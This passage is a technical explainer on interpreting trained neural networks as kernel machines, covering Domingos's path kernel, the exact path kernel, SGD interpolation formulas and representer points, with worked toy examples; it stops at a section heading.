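# What Counts as a Valid Explanation of a Trained Neural Network's Predictions

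## Training, kernels and the questions one can ask about a prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters through many small corrections based on a set of examples, and the trained network then gives answers for new inputs. Nobody writes down the rule that leads from input to answer, so people who depend on an answer often want it explained. One kind of explanation traces the answer back to the training examples. Theorists have shown that, under certain conditions, a trained network's output equals a sum with one term for each training example, or the output of a kernel machine, an older and simpler kind of model that compares a new input with stored data. Researchers disagree about whether rewriting the output this way explains the prediction.

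### A husky on snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a classifier that mistakes huskies for wolves. They hand-picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They used the 20 photos to train only a simple linear classifier, which took its features from Google's pretrained Inception neural network.

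The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing an explanation with each image, 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Much larger models still make this kind of mistake. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) sorts 124 misleading correlations found in tests of vision-language models. In one example, a model labels a person as wet because there is a lake nearby.

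### Training by gradient descent

Write the classifier as a function f(x, w), where x is the photo turned into numbers and w is the list of parameters. Let a positive output mean "wolf" and a negative one "husky". Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(w), which adds up over the training examples how far each output lies from the right answer. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(w), is a list of slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, again and again:

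w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Every item in this recipe is open to inspection, so in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to the complexity of what the recipe produces.

A toy husky classifier with invented numbers is small enough to calculate by hand. Two numbers describe each photo. The first is the amount of snow, from 0 to 2, and the second is a face score, positive for wolf-like and negative for husky-like. The four training photos are wolf A (2, 1), wolf B (2, 0), husky C (0, −1) and husky D (0, −2). The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. The target is +1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. With both weights at 0, every output is 0 and the loss is 2. From there,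 one step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 adds 0.1 × target × photo to the weights for each of the four photos. That brings both weights to 0.4 and the loss to 0.24, with all four photos on the correct side of zero. For a new photo of a husky on snow, (2, −1), the output is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.4, so the model classifies the husky as a wolf.

If the learning rate shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows in inverse proportion, the path of the parameters approaches a smooth curve that obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w), called gradient flow. Theorists often start with gradient flow because they can analyse it directly with calculus.

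Real training takes finite steps, and the result can differ noticeably from the limit of infinitely small steps. Along a direction in which the loss has constant curvature S, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS. Once S exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, and the parameter swings from one side of the minimum to the other, moving further away each time. The toy example's steepest curvature is about 9.2, so its training diverges at any learning rate above roughly 0.22. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how the curvature in actual networks tends to climb during training until it reaches about 2/η. The parameters then begin to oscillate, the oscillation pushes the curvature back down, and training hovers at this "edge of stability" without diverging.

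Gradient flow does not follow such a path. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, calls this a critical problem because so much theory uses gradient flow as its model of gradient descent. This matters for what follows because the best-known theorem that turns a network into a kernel machine, from Domingos (2020), *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, assumes gradient flow. Domingos judged the small-step assumption to be generally a good approximation in practice, which now looks too generous. The kernel approach may still work, because Bell and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, derived a kernel form that holds for finite steps.

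### Kernel machines

A kernel machine predicts by comparing the input with examples it has kept:

f(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are stored training examples, each aᵢ is a weight for one of them, and b is a constant. The kernel K takes two inputs and returns a number that measures how alike they are. That number is an inner product, which is found by computing a list of features for each input, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The lists can be infinitely long, because many kernels have a short formula that gives K without computing them. The most successful kernel machines, support vector machines, were developed at Bell Labs around 1990 and, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery*, dominated machine learning until deep networks overtook them in 2012.

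The toy classifier is already a kernel machine. Its two weights are just the four photos, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1, added together. Its output is therefore the sum above, with b = 0 and K the inner product of two photos' numbers. For the husky on snow it runs like this:

| Stored photo | Weight aᵢ | Similarity K(x, xᵢ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf A (2, 1) | +0.1 | 3 | +0.3 |
| Wolf B (2, 0) | +0.1 | 4 | +0.4 |
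| Husky C (0, −1) | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Husky D (0, −2) | −0.1 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | +0.4 |

People find such a model readable because the sum attaches a number to each of several particular photos, which anyone can look at, whereas parameters mean little to a human reader. Someone who compares wolves A and B with the misjudged husky will probably notice the snow.

"Similarity" here means only what the kernel computes. Husky C has the same face score as the new photo, but husky D gets the higher similarity because its numbers are bigger. The four contributions also don't isolate the effect of the snow. A different split of the same output does, with +0.8 from snow and −0.4 from the face. Both splits add up to exactly 0.4.

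### The neural tangent kernel

The weights of a deep network are not a plain sum of photos, because its output depends on its parameters in a nonlinear way. It still has a kernel at every moment of training. Take the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters at two inputs, and form the inner product:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, w) · ∇f(x′, w)

This is the gradient kernel, and for a neural network its usual name is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It is large and positive when the parameter changes that raise the output on one input also raise it on the other. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives the rate at which the output on any input x changes:

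df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ K(x, xᵢ)

The factor ℓᵢ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on example i. For the toy's squared error, it is the output minus the target. At each instant, every training photo pulls on the husky's score with a strength equal to its remaining error times the kernel. Nothing in the equation depends on the size or design of the network. Sutherland (2024) points out in the lecture notes *Neural Tangent Kernels* that if the kernel stayed constant throughout training, this would be exactly the equation for training a kernel machine by gradient flow on the same data.

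The kernel generally changes during training, because the gradients depend on w, which changes. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found an idealised case in which the kernel stays constant. They considered fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities and random Gaussian starting weights, divided the signals between layers by the square root of the layer's width, and let the number of neurons in every hidden layer go to infinity. The kernel at the start of training is random in a finite network, but in this limit it becomes a fixed function that depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its starting parameters, and it stays the same throughout training. Training spreads the change over so many neurons that each one barely changes, although together they change the output a great deal. With squared error, the infinitely wide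 network becomes a kernel machine whose kernel is fixed before training rather than learned.

This result has a serious limitation. The hidden features in such a network stay as they were at random initialisation, yet people think deep networks are useful largely because they learn good features. Sutherland cites a proof that kernel methods need, roughly, exponentially many examples to learn a single ReLU unit (a common type of artificial neuron), while gradient descent on the unit itself needs only polynomially many. Simon and colleagues, including Jacot, conclude that this is the wrong infinite-width limit to study, since another choice of scaling gives infinitely wide networks that do learn features.

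The fixed-kernel picture holds exactly or nearly in some real cases. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that it approximately describes the fine-tuning of language models. It describes the husky classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues exactly, because training changed only the linear layer, and the gradient of that layer's score with respect to its weights is the fixed vector of Inception features. For networks whose kernel changes during training, Domingos adds up the gradient kernel along the whole path of training and calls the total the path kernel.

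### Three meanings of "why"

Someone who asks why the network labeled the husky "wolf" may want to know how the trained network got from this photo to this answer. For the toy model, the full explanation is one line: 0.4 times the snow score plus 0.4 times the face score. Giving it requires knowing the two weights but not the training photos. In a large network, the explanation has to account for a huge number of parameters. Mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is the search for the mechanism, meaning the internal parts whose interaction produces the output.

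The question may instead be why training produced a network that computes the answer that way. For the toy, the photos fully explain this. Its snow weight comes entirely from wolves A and B, since neither husky had any snow to push it down. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate "why did a model do X on Y input" from "why did the model develop this behavior?" They complain that most mechanistic work describes what a model computes but not how it came to compute it. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts the distinction from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, whose four questions about animal behaviour, published in 1963, treat mechanism and development separately.

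Or the person may want to know what would have had to differ for the prediction to be "husky". That question has no definite answer until one says what is allowed to vary. Replacing the snow in the new photo with bare ground lowers the toy model's output from 0.4 to −0.4, which changes the prediction to "husky". If the photo stays the same but the training set gains one more correctly labelled husky on snow, the same single step of training gives −0.1, which is also "husky".

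A table of contributions does not reliably give answers of this last sort. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction among the features of the input, distinguishes the split from the effect of an intervention and lists confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation. The same distinction applies to training examples. Removing wolf B lowers the toy's output after one step to 0, a fall of exactly the 0.4 that the table assigns to B. From the second step on, the fall and the table no longer match, because B's absence changes the errors left on the other photos, and so changes their contributions too. Biderman and colleagues note that "the effect of an example" can itself mean two things: its average effect over reshuffled and repeated training runs, or its effect on this particular model with the actual run held fixed.

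*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that credit an output to input features, to training data or to internal components, and finds that all three kinds use the same few techniques, such as gradients and deliberate perturbation. This overlap adds to the confusion, because a score for a training photo and a score for a neuron can come from nearly identical arithmetic but be used to answer different questions.

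### The dispute

Domingos writes that knowing deep networks are effectively kernel machines "greatly ameliorates" their opacity, because the weights become a superposition of training examples and the kernel supplies the exact space in which to look for examples close to the input. On this view, a sum that gives wolf A +0.3 and wolf B +0.4, with nothing left over, explains the output. Others hold that the sum explains the wrong thing, or nothing. Someone who asks how the husky photo led to "wolf" needs to know how much weight the classifier put on snow, which a sum over training photos does not isolate. Someone who wants to repair the classifier needs to know that the training set has no huskies on snow, and no term in the sum can represent a missing photo. A defender can reply that the sum still reveals the gap, because the two training photos that the kernel matches most strongly with this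 husky are both wolves.

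## Writing a prediction as a sum over training examples

The husky table has no remainder because the toy classifier is linear, so its gradients stay the same as the weights change. In a deep network, the gradients change during training. A sum over training examples can still be exact, but it has to be calculated using the parameters' values throughout training.

### Domingos's theorem

Domingos proved his theorem for any model f(x, w) that is differentiable in its parameters and trained by gradient flow from initial parameters w₀ for a time T. The proof consists of applying the chain rule twice and then integrating.

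Pick a query x, meaning an input whose prediction someone wants explained. As the parameters move, the output on x moves too, and the chain rule adds up the effect of every parameter wⱼ:

df(x)/dt = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ)(dwⱼ/dt)

Gradient flow sets the speed of each parameter to minus the slope of the loss. The loss is a sum over training examples, and it depends on the parameters only through the outputs on those examples. The chain rule therefore applies again:

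dwⱼ/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ

Here ℓᵢ′ is again the loss slope on example i. Now substitute this speed into the equation for the output, and add up over parameters before adding up over examples. The products of slopes combine into the gradient kernel at time t, Kₜ(x, xᵢ), which gives the equation already met with the neural tangent kernel:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

Integrating from the start of training to the end gives

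f(x, w_T) = f(x, w₀) − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

This is already an exact decomposition, with the starting output as one part and a contribution from each training example. Domingos takes one more step to reach the form of a kernel machine. He defines the path kernel as the gradient kernel added up over training,

K_path(x, x′) = ∫₀ᵀ Kₜ(x, x′) dt

and then multiplies and divides each contribution by K_path(x, xᵢ):

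f(x, w_T) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K_path(x, xᵢ)

Here b is the model's output before training, f(x, w₀). Each weight aᵢ is the negative of the average loss derivative ℓᵢ′ over training, with each moment weighted by the gradient kernel at that moment.

Inputs that look very different can be close under the path kernel. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks can be arbitrarily far apart on the axis but are all close together in gradient space.

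Some of the output, including the starting output, can't be attributed to any training example. If the loss includes a penalty on the parameters, as in weight decay, the penalty adds a separate integral, which Domingos also puts into b.

### What Domingos concluded

The same calculation applies to the parameters. Integrating their speed over training gives

w_T = w₀ − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓᵢ′(t) ∇f(xᵢ, wₜ) dt

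This is what Domingos means when he says that a network's weights are "a superposition of the training examples". In a deep network, each example is represented by the model's gradient on it. The gradient is a list with one number for every parameter, and it changes during training. On this view, applying the network to a query amounts to comparing the query with every stored example at once and adding up the results. The computation this takes doesn't grow with the number of examples, because they all share the same parameters.

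Domingos uses this picture to explain why deep networks often seem to memorise training examples and replay them, and why their performance can fall quickly as a query moves away from the training data. He would expect both of a kernel machine, which he says "simply memorizes the data" and uses it directly. Memorizing in this sense does not imply that the examples can be recovered. The toy classifier has two weights, and nobody could reconstruct the four training photos from two numbers.

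Domingos thinks the theorem casts doubt on deep learning's reputation for finding useful features by itself, unlike older methods that relied on features people designed. In his view deep learning also relies on predefined features, namely the gradients of a predefined function, and "all that gradient descent does is select features from this space". His claim about interpretability also depends on the features being predefined, since it needs a known space in which to compare examples.

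Whether these features are "predefined" depends on what the word means. The architecture fixes the formula for ∇f(x, w) before training begins, but the gradient's value depends on w, which is learned from the data. In the infinitely wide networks studied by Jacot and colleagues, the features do not change during training. In an ordinary network, the gradients can change greatly, and the path kernel includes gradients from throughout training. Someone can accept the whole proof and still call that change a learned representation.

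### Weights that change with the query

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, object that Domingos's theorem yields only the form of a kernel machine. In a real kernel machine, the weight of each stored example and the constant b are the same for every query, but in Domingos's formula both depend on the query x. The weight aᵢ is an average over training in which each moment is weighted by the gradient kernel between x and xᵢ, and b is the untrained model's output on x.

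An invented example shows how a training example's weight can vary between queries. Suppose training lasts two units of time, and one wolf photo has a loss slope of −1 during the first unit and −0.2 during the second, when the network has mostly fitted it. For query A, the gradient kernel with this photo is 3 in the first unit and 1 in the second. For query B, it is 1 and then 3. The path kernel is 4 for both queries, so by that measure the photo is equally similar to A and B. But the photo contributes 1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2 to the output on A and 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 to the output on B. Dividing these contributions by the path kernel gives the photo a weight of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B.

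The gradient kernel can also be negative. If the kernel for some query C is 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second, the path kernel is 0 while the contribution is 0.8, and no weight multiplied by 0 gives 0.8. Domingos's last step divides by the path kernel, so it fails here, although the integral before it is still valid.

In a remark after the proof, Domingos acknowledges that the weights depend on the query x. He argues that they still play much the same role as in a support vector machine, since examples to which the loss was more sensitive during training get more weight. That is fair as a rough description, but once the weights may vary freely with the query, almost any function can be written as Σᵢ aᵢ(x) K(x, xᵢ) + b(x). We therefore learn very little about a network from this form alone, and have to look at how the weights are computed.

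Domingos points out that moving the loss slope from the weight into the kernel makes every weight −1. But this doesn't solve the problem, because a kernel must be symmetric and the new "kernel" isn't. It contains the loss slope at xᵢ but not at x, so swapping the two inputs changes its value. Bell and colleagues, in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, reject a similar construction by Chen and colleagues (2021) for this reason.

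Courtois and colleagues prefer to stop the proof at the integral. At any moment of training, the loss slopes are the same for every query, so the network's time derivative, df(x)/dt, is exactly a kernel machine with weights −ℓᵢ′(t), kernel Kₜ and no constant. The trained network is the starting model plus a continuous succession of these kernel machines, each with its own weights and kernel. In his discussion, Domingos similarly likens gradient descent to boosting, a method that builds a strong predictor by adding many weak ones.

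Despite this objection, the contributions remain well defined and still add up to the output. But the objection weakens the claim that the path kernel is the exact measure for finding relevant examples. In the invented case, someone who ranked photos by path kernel would treat the wolf photo as equally relevant to A and B, and irrelevant to C. A reader who wants to know what went into an output should look at the contributions themselves.

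### Steps of finite size

Real training moves in steps, and the integral has to become a sum over them. Courtois and colleagues derive the discrete version by expanding the output around the parameters at the start of each step and keeping only the linear part. With step sizes η₀, η₁ and so on, they get

f(x, w_N) = f(x, w₀) − Σᵢ Σₛ ηₛ ℓᵢ′(s) Kₛ(x, xᵢ) + O(Σₛ ηₛ²)

The last term is the error, which is at most on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. Halving the step sizes and taking twice as many steps halves that sum. For a linear model, the error is zero, as in the husky table.

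The strength of this guarantee depends on the training run. In one of their experiments, Courtois and colleagues take 10,000 steps of size 0.01, so the squared step sizes add up to 1. A bound of order 1 is weak when the target outputs are +1 and −1. The actual error may be much smaller, because it depends on how far the parameters move in each step, and they move less as the gradient shrinks.

Bell and colleagues got rid of the error altogether with their exact path kernel. The idea is to look at what happens inside a step. Gradient descent computes the training gradients once, at the parameters wₛ, and jumps to wₛ₊₁. Draw a straight line between the two points, wₛ(t) = wₛ + t(wₛ₊₁ − wₛ), with t running from 0 to 1. The change in the output on x is the integral of its rate of change along this line. The direction of the line is minus η times the sum of the training gradients at wₛ, each multiplied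 by its loss slope. Putting that in gives

f(x, wₛ₊₁) − f(x, wₛ) = −η Σᵢ ℓᵢ′(wₛ) ∇f(xᵢ, wₛ) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(x, wₛ(t)) dt

The training gradients stay fixed throughout the step because the optimiser computes them only once, to determine the step. The query's gradient changes along the line because it measures how the output on x responds at each point. Averaging it over the line captures the whole change in the output, even when the step is long. Summing over all steps gives a decomposition that needs neither gradient flow nor small steps, so it also covers training at the edge of stability.

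A model with one parameter can illustrate the difference. Let f(x, w) = w²x, with w = 1 initially. The training points are (1, 0) and (2, 3). The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the two points, and the step size is 0.1. The query is x = 1.

1. The outputs on the training points are 1 and 2, and the targets are 0 and 3. The errors are therefore 1 and −1, and averaging over two examples makes the loss slopes 0.5 and −0.5.
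2. The gradient of the output is 2wx, which is 2 for the first training point and 4 for the second.
3. The gradient of the loss is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the parameter moves from 1 to 1.1.
4. The output on the query is w², which rises from 1 to 1.21, a change of 0.21.
5. The query's gradient is 2w. It grows from 2 to 2.2 along the step and averages 2.1.
6. The point (1, 0) contributes −0.1 × 0.5 × 2 × 2.1 = −0.21, and the point (2, 3) contributes 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 × 2.1 = 0.42.

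The two contributions add up to 0.21. The first-order sum is 0.20 because it uses the query's gradient at the start of the step, which is 2 instead of 2.1. If the same model follows gradient flow for a time of 0.1, its parameter ends at about 1.064 rather than 1.1. Domingos's integral exactly decomposes the output of this second model.

| Method | Contribution of (1, 0) | Contribution of (2, 3) | Change in f(1) |
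|---|---|---|---|
| Exact path kernel, one step of 0.1 | −0.21 | +0.42 | 0.21 |
| First-order sum, one step of 0.1 | −0.20 | +0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient flow for a time of 0.1 | −0.23 | +0.36 | 0.13 |

Running the flow for longer would not bring it to 1.21, because it approaches the loss minimum at w² = 1.2 from below, while the actual step overshoots it. The example also shows that the bias depends on the query. The bias is the model's output before training, which accounts for 1 of the final 1.21 here and would be 2 for a query of x = 2.

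### Computing the exact path kernel

The algorithm needs a copy of the parameters from every step of training. For each step, it loads the saved parameters and computes the gradient of the output on every training example. It then averages the query's gradient over many points along the line to the next saved state, takes the inner product of this average with each training gradient, and multiplies by the loss slope and the step size. Summing these products over all steps gives each example's contribution.

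Bell and colleagues tested this on two small problems. The first had three clusters of points in 100 dimensions and a network with one hidden layer. With 100 points along each step, the sum matched the network's outputs to machine precision. The second used a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 200 points per step. When they used only one point per step (the first-order sum), the result visibly differed from the network's predictions. Small gaps like the one between 0.20 and 0.21 in the example can therefore add up to a serious error over a real training run.

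The method is hard to use on large models mainly because it requires so much computation. Explaining one prediction requires a gradient for every training example at every step, which at least repeats the gradient computation of the original training run. Several queries can share that computation, but storing the gradients for later is impractical even for a modest network. With 100,000 parameters, ten outputs and 10,000 training images, the gradients for a single step contain ten billion numbers, or about 40 gigabytes. Bell and colleagues recomputed them from the saved parameters instead.

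### When the sum becomes one kernel machine

A kernel has to treat its two inputs alike, but in the exact sum the query's gradient varies along each step while the training gradients stay fixed, so the sum is not yet a kernel machine. Bell and colleagues therefore make two copies of the input space, one for stored training points and one for queries. A photo's features are its gradient at the start of each step if it is in the training copy, and its gradients along the whole step if it is in the query copy. The function is then an ordinary inner product of features for every pair of points, which makes it symmetric and positive semi-definite, as a kernel must be.

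A photo from the training set can therefore have two different similarities to another training photo, depending on whether it is treated as a query or as a stored point. As a query moves towards a training point, its kernel values needn't approach those of the stored point. This doesn't affect the prediction, which uses only similarities between queries and stored points.

The bias b also has to be the same for every input. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting all last-layer weights to zero before training, so that the untrained network gives every input the same output. With ten classes, that output is a log-probability of log(1/10), or about −2.3, for each class. Only the last layer changes at the first training step, because the earlier layers receive their gradients through weights that are still zero. If a network's initial outputs differ between inputs, letting b depend on x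 keeps the sum exact, while using a constant b introduces an error as large as the initial differences.

That choice matters a great deal for fine-tuning, where training starts from a network already trained on other data. The starting output then includes all the effects of that earlier training. A sum over the fine-tuning examples accounts only for the change since then, so it could be exact and still leave most of the prediction in b.

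We still need weights that don't change from step to step. Each step has its own loss slopes, so the formula is generally a collection of kernel machines, one per step. With squared error, the slopes keep changing as training reduces the errors. In the w²x example, the errors go from 1 and −1 to 1.21 and −0.58 after the single step. Bell and colleagues show that the slopes stay constant for classifiers trained on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

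At first sight this is surprising. A classifier that already gives a training photo 99% for the correct label surely learns less from it than one that gives it 50%. The explanation lies in what counts as the output. Bell and colleagues include the final layer that turns raw scores into log-probabilities as part of the network. The loss is then just minus the output for the correct class, so its slope is −1 for that class and 0 for all others. The label alone determines it. Other choices of output lead to other slopes for the same network and the same loss:

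| Quantity taken as the output | Slope when the correct class has probability 0.5 | Slope when it has probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | −2 | −1.01 |
| Log-probability of the correct class | −1 | −1 |
| Raw score of the correct class | −0.5 | −0.01 |

Domingos uses the probability as the output and gets the slope −1/p. The parameters move in exactly the same way in every row because the gradient compensates for the change in slope. For example, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. A well-fitted photo still changes the network little, but this now shows up in the kernel instead of the weight, because the photo's gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1. Bell and colleagues warn that the reduction fails if one counts the log-probability layer as part of the loss.

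The reduction is therefore correct, with some qualifications. It decomposes log-probabilities; for raw scores, the exact sum over steps still holds, but the single set of weights does not. With several classes, the kernel returns a table for each pair of inputs, with one number for every pair of classes. Examples can still matter by different amounts despite their equal weights, because those differences are now inside the kernel.

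It is also less special than it looks, because training with any loss, even squared error, yields a single kernel machine once stored points and queries may have different features. A stored example's features are then its gradient at each step multiplied by the loss slope it had at that step. The function is still an inner product of features, so it is still a kernel on the two copies, and all the weights are now equal. But a stored photo's features depend on its label and on how badly the network was doing on it at each step, which is some way from what people usually mean by similarity. Calling the network a kernel machine therefore adds little to the exact sum, which is the substantial result.

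*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) develops a generalised exact path kernel. It keeps the exact sum but drops the reduction to one kernel, along with the strict conditions that the reduction requires.

### Random batches and other optimisers

Most networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each step instead of the full dataset. For one recorded training run, the sum needs only a small adjustment to include just the examples in the batch at each step. Domingos makes this adjustment in a remark, and the exact path kernel also allows it.

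Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, ask what holds on average over all the batches that training might have drawn. They replace the jumps of SGD with a continuous random process Z, which follows gradient flow with added noise:

dZ = −∇L(Z) dt + √η Σ(Z)^½ dW

Here W is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random jitter, and Σ is the covariance of the batch gradients, which describes how much they scatter around the full gradient. Earlier work showed that the average of a smooth function of the parameters over runs of SGD differs from its average over this process by an amount of order η. The network's output on a query is such a function if the network is smooth.

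From there the argument resembles Domingos's. Itô's formula, the version of the chain rule for random processes, splits the change in the output into several parts. The flow part gives the familiar sum over training examples. The noise part averages to zero. A further part comes from the combination of the noise with the curvature of the output, and it carries a factor of η, so it goes into the error. The result is

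E[f(x, w_k)] = f(x, w₀) − E[∫ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ K(x, xᵢ) dt] + O(η)

where N is the number of training examples, the integral runs over the training time kη, and the gradient kernel and loss slopes follow the random process. Guo and colleagues prove similar formulas for three other optimisers. Momentum keeps part of the previous step's direction. RMSprop rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Adam does both.

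| Optimiser | What changes in the sum | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | The gradient kernel follows a random path | η |
| SGD with momentum | An example's gradient goes on acting at later times, with exponentially fading strength | η |
| RMSprop | The kernel gives less weight to parameters whose gradients have recently been large | η |
| Adam | Both changes together | √η |

With momentum, the kernel compares the query's current gradient with a training example's gradient from earlier in training. With RMSprop and Adam, the rescaling depends on the gradients of all the examples. The similarity measure used to compute one photo's term therefore depends partly on the other photos, which makes it harder to attribute the term to that photo alone.

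The weaker result for Adam matters because Adam is so widely used. At a learning rate of 0.0001, an error of order η is of order 0.0001, while one of order √η is of order 0.01. Both are multiplied by constants that nobody knows for a real network. Guo and colleagues trace the difference to how Adam's momentum feeds batch noise back into the parameters. In practice people keep Adam's momentum setting fixed, often at 0.9, so the noise doesn't fade fast enough as the learning rate falls. The RMSprop result holds only if its running average covers more and more steps as the learning rate shrinks.

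All four theorems assume smooth networks, which excludes networks with ReLU units because the ReLU function has a kink. Guo and colleagues explain that the argument works within each region of parameter space where the same units are active, but that training may cross between regions repeatedly, and they leave that problem open. Their image classifiers use ReLU, so the proofs don't cover those experiments.

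The bigger limitation for explanation is that the stochastic formulas decompose an expected output, which is an average over possible training runs, most of which never took place. Someone with a single trained classifier wants to know why it misclassified the husky, and another run with different batches might have got it right. The exact path kernel applies to the actual run, but it requires a saved record of every training step, which the stochastic formulas don't need in order to hold.

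A follow-up, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026), works out the terms of order η in the error for SGD, leaving an error of order η². One new term is again a sum over training examples, but its kernel gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. This term corrects for the finite step size, so it appears even without random batches. SGD adds another term, which combines the curvature of the network's output on the query with the scatter of the batch gradients. That term depends on how much the examples' gradients differ from one another, so it isn't a similarity between the query and any one example, and it grows as the batches get smaller.

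## Sums computed from the finished network alone

The sums in the previous section follow the parameters through training, but people who download a published model usually have only the final parameters. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, study this situation, assuming that the training data is also available. They ask how much the model would change if training continued without a given example, because they see no clear way to "go back in time" and find what each example contributed during training. Some exact sums over training examples can still be computed from only the finished network and the data, because the last layer of most networks is linear.

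### Representer points

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) splits a network into two parts. The first part, which ends at the last hidden layer, turns an input x into a list of features h(x). The second part, the last layer, multiplies the features by its weights W and adds the results to get the raw score f(x) = W · h(x). The method requires a loss that includes a penalty λ‖W‖², which is λ times the sum of the squared last-layer weights.

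Suppose that training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. For the last layer, this means

Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ h(xᵢ) + 2λW = 0

Solving for W gives

W = Σᵢ αᵢ h(xᵢ), with αᵢ = −ℓᵢ′ / 2λ

and multiplying both sides by the features of a query x gives

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ h(xᵢ) · h(x)

This is an exact decomposition of the raw score, and it holds even if the stationary point isn't the best possible solution. A representer point is a training example together with its weight αᵢ. (Yeh and colleagues average the loss over n examples, so their αᵢ also has n in the denominator.) Each weight is the same for every query and no constant is left over, so this is a kernel machine in the ordinary sense, unlike Domingos's formula.

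The toy husky classifier consists of a last layer only, with the snow and face scores as its features. Add a penalty equal to the sum of its squared weights, so that λ = 1, and train it until it stops changing. The snow weight ends at about 0.32 and the face weight at 0.42. Each αᵢ is half the error that remains on that photo. For the husky on snow, (2, −1), the sum is:

| Training photo | Target | Final output | Weight αᵢ | Similarity | Contribution |
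|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf A | +1 | 1.05 | −0.03 | 3 | −0.08 |
| Wolf B | +1 | 0.63 | +0.18 | 4 | +0.74 |
| Husky C | −1 | −0.42 | −0.29 | 1 | −0.29 |
| Husky D | −1 | −0.84 | −0.08 | 2 | −0.16 |
| Total | | | | | +0.21 |

Wolf A now counts slightly against "wolf" because the classifier overshoots its target on that photo. The weights describe a balance at the end of training between the examples' remaining pull on the last layer and the pull of the penalty. They don't depend on how training reached that point, so two training runs that end at the same network have the same representer points.

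With cross-entropy loss, overshooting can't happen, so an example's weight is always positive for its labeled class and negative for every other class. Many networks also have last-layer features that are never negative, so the similarities aren't negative either. In such a network, the sign of a contribution depends only on the example's label, and any further information has to come from the contribution's size.

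Yeh and colleagues call examples with positive contributions excitatory and those with negative contributions inhibitory. They consider the inhibitory ones especially useful because they suggest why a network did not give some other answer. In one test, an image classifier misclassified 15 of 181 antelope photos, 12 of them as deer. All 12 had the same four training images among their most inhibitory examples for "antelope". Those four images show antelopes with another animal, such as an elephant or a zebra, and are labeled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the network learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appears with a large object.

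The labels are a problem in the data, but their link to these 12 errors is less certain. Since αᵢ doesn't depend on the query, examples with large weights tend to appear on every list. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, reports that all test inputs of one class get nearly identical rankings. Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, cite the criticism that representer points explain classes rather than individual predictions. The same four images might therefore top the lists of the 166 antelopes that the network got right. If so, we would learn something about the class "antelope" from them, but not why the network got these 12 photos wrong.

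Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) give a reason to keep the weights independent of the query. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, they prove that only scores of this form, a fixed importance multiplied by a kernel similarity, satisfy a set of axioms they consider natural.

### Without the penalty or the stationary point

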